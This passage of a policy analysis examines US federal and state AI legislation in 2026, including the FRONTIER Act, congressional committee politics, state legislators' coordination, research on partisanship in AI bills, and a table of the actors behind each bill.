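The Democratic victories mean that Trahan no longer needs Obernolte to get a federal bill through the House. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, she may advance the FRONTIER Act without him. Her new version would let stricter state laws survive, expand incident reporting, and require developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. She would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so losing Obernolte could hurt the bill's chances later.

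Obernolte had told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing on the bill in November and perhaps a vote in December. In early December the bill was still pending in committee, and Trahan had not published the full text of her revision. The House had originally referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The two committees have separate chairs and timetables.

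Congress could bring AI under a single select committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but committee leaders have since begun lobbying against it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee on AI with the House, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, will probably chair that committee from January. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. Congress could therefore begin the year with several competing plans and no agreement on which committee should choose between them.

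In November, Democrats and Republicans also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Its three chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, one of the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act. The caucus plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. It can't subpoena a company or send a bill to the floor, so its influence will depend on what its members can learn and whom they can persuade.

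### State legislators as policy entrepreneurs

Wiener, Bores and Fiefia fit the usual definition of policy entrepreneurs because they all spent years, or risked their careers, on a subject that few of their colleagues followed. They needed allies, because a state legislator with a handful of staff may face lobbyists from several of the world's largest companies. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont, told Axios that often only one or two people in a statehouse try to lead on AI, and that this can be very isolating.

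Bores said that lobbyists had been going from state to state, sometimes giving different people different accounts. To deal with this, he founded a private Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators". When Axios reported on the group, it had nine members from seven states, including Wiener, Priestley and Bauer-Kahan. They exchange bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them, so they can find out the same day if a company tells a California legislator that a rule belongs in federal law and a Vermont legislator that it needs more study.

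The group also gives state legislators some of the advantages that trade associations give companies. If an association sends the same argument to all 50 state capitals, the legislators can share one reply. But all nine members were Democrats, which makes the group less useful in the many legislatures that Republicans control. Fiefia and Priestley co-chair a separate task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers from both parties.

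### How AI bills become partisan

In a study of 129 state legislators from 44 states, Jacobson and colleagues asked what makes a new issue partisan. They identify four possible triggers: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill is attached to. Early supporters of AI bills could use what the researchers call "subsystem shopping", presenting a bill as being about privacy or employment, for example, depending on where it will meet the least resistance.

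The survey found that Democrats and Republicans agreed much more about AI's risks than about how to oversee it. Given a choice between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans (53%) preferred less formal oversight, and another 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to.

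Changing a bill's focus can win votes, as it did in Idaho in 2019 for a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first said the software might be racially biased, which opponents disputed. After the sponsor emphasised transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, the Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans voted against a bill requiring certain employers to report applicants' race.

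These cases took place between 2019 and 2022, and none involved frontier AI. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they may have missed bills that failed because of partisanship. Their account still fits the state laws quite well. SB 53 and the signed version of RAISE rely on disclosure, the mildest tool in the earlier bills, even though Democrats held the legislature and the governorship in both states. Lawmakers there therefore compromised more with governors and companies than with Republicans.

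The FRONTIER Act fits less well, because three of its six sponsors are Republicans even though it contains audits, heavy fines and an emergency power to halt development. Politicians who would reject such strong measures for hiring software may accept them when they fear a catastrophe. The dispute over preemption doesn't follow party lines neatly either, since DeSantis, Blackburn and Fiefia have all defended states' power to regulate AI. Obernolte's response to Trahan's revision will test whether agreement across parties can survive a bill drafted mainly by one of them.

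### The main actors at each stage

A list of supporters does not show what would have happened without them. SB 53 might have become law even without Anthropic, and HB 286 might have failed even without the White House. Evidence of influence is stronger when someone asks for a particular change, legislators make it, and a group then changes its position, as Public Knowledge did over the FRONTIER Act. It is weaker when the only source is a politician or campaigner describing their own influence. The formal decision, such as a governor's signature, is the easiest part to identify, but it reveals little about who persuaded the governor.

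The words in brackets show how much confidence the evidence supports. For enforcement, the table names whoever holds that power, because these laws are too new to judge how well they are being enforced.

| Bill | Attention | Drafting | Decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Experts and campaign groups (medium) | Wiener and the sponsoring groups, with changes for developers (high) | Newsom's veto (high) | None |
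| SB 53, California | Wiener and Newsom's academic advisers (medium) | Wiener, following the advisers' report (high) | Newsom (high) | State attorney general (high) |
| RAISE Act, New York | Bores and campaign groups (medium) | Bores and Gounardes, then Hochul (high) | Hochul (high) | State attorney general (high) |
| SB 315, Illinois | Earlier state laws (low) | State legislators (low) | Legislature and governor (high) | Too early to tell |
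| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Fathom and the bills' authors (low) | McNerney with Fathom; Bauer-Kahan (medium) | Newsom (high) | Too early to tell |
| HB 286, Utah | Fiefia (medium) | Fiefia (medium) | State Senate, under White House pressure (medium) | None |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Industry and its allies in Congress (medium) | House Republicans and Cruz (high) | The Senate, after Blackburn forced the vote (high) | None |
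| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act | State laws and more capable models (low) | Trahan and Obernolte, with changes for campaign groups (high) | Pending | None yet |
| Senate draft | July's incidents and Coxon's warning (medium) | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (high) | No agreement among the negotiators (high) | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Incidents and expert warnings (medium) | Sanders and Casar (medium) | No vote; Republican majorities made passage unlikely (high) | None |
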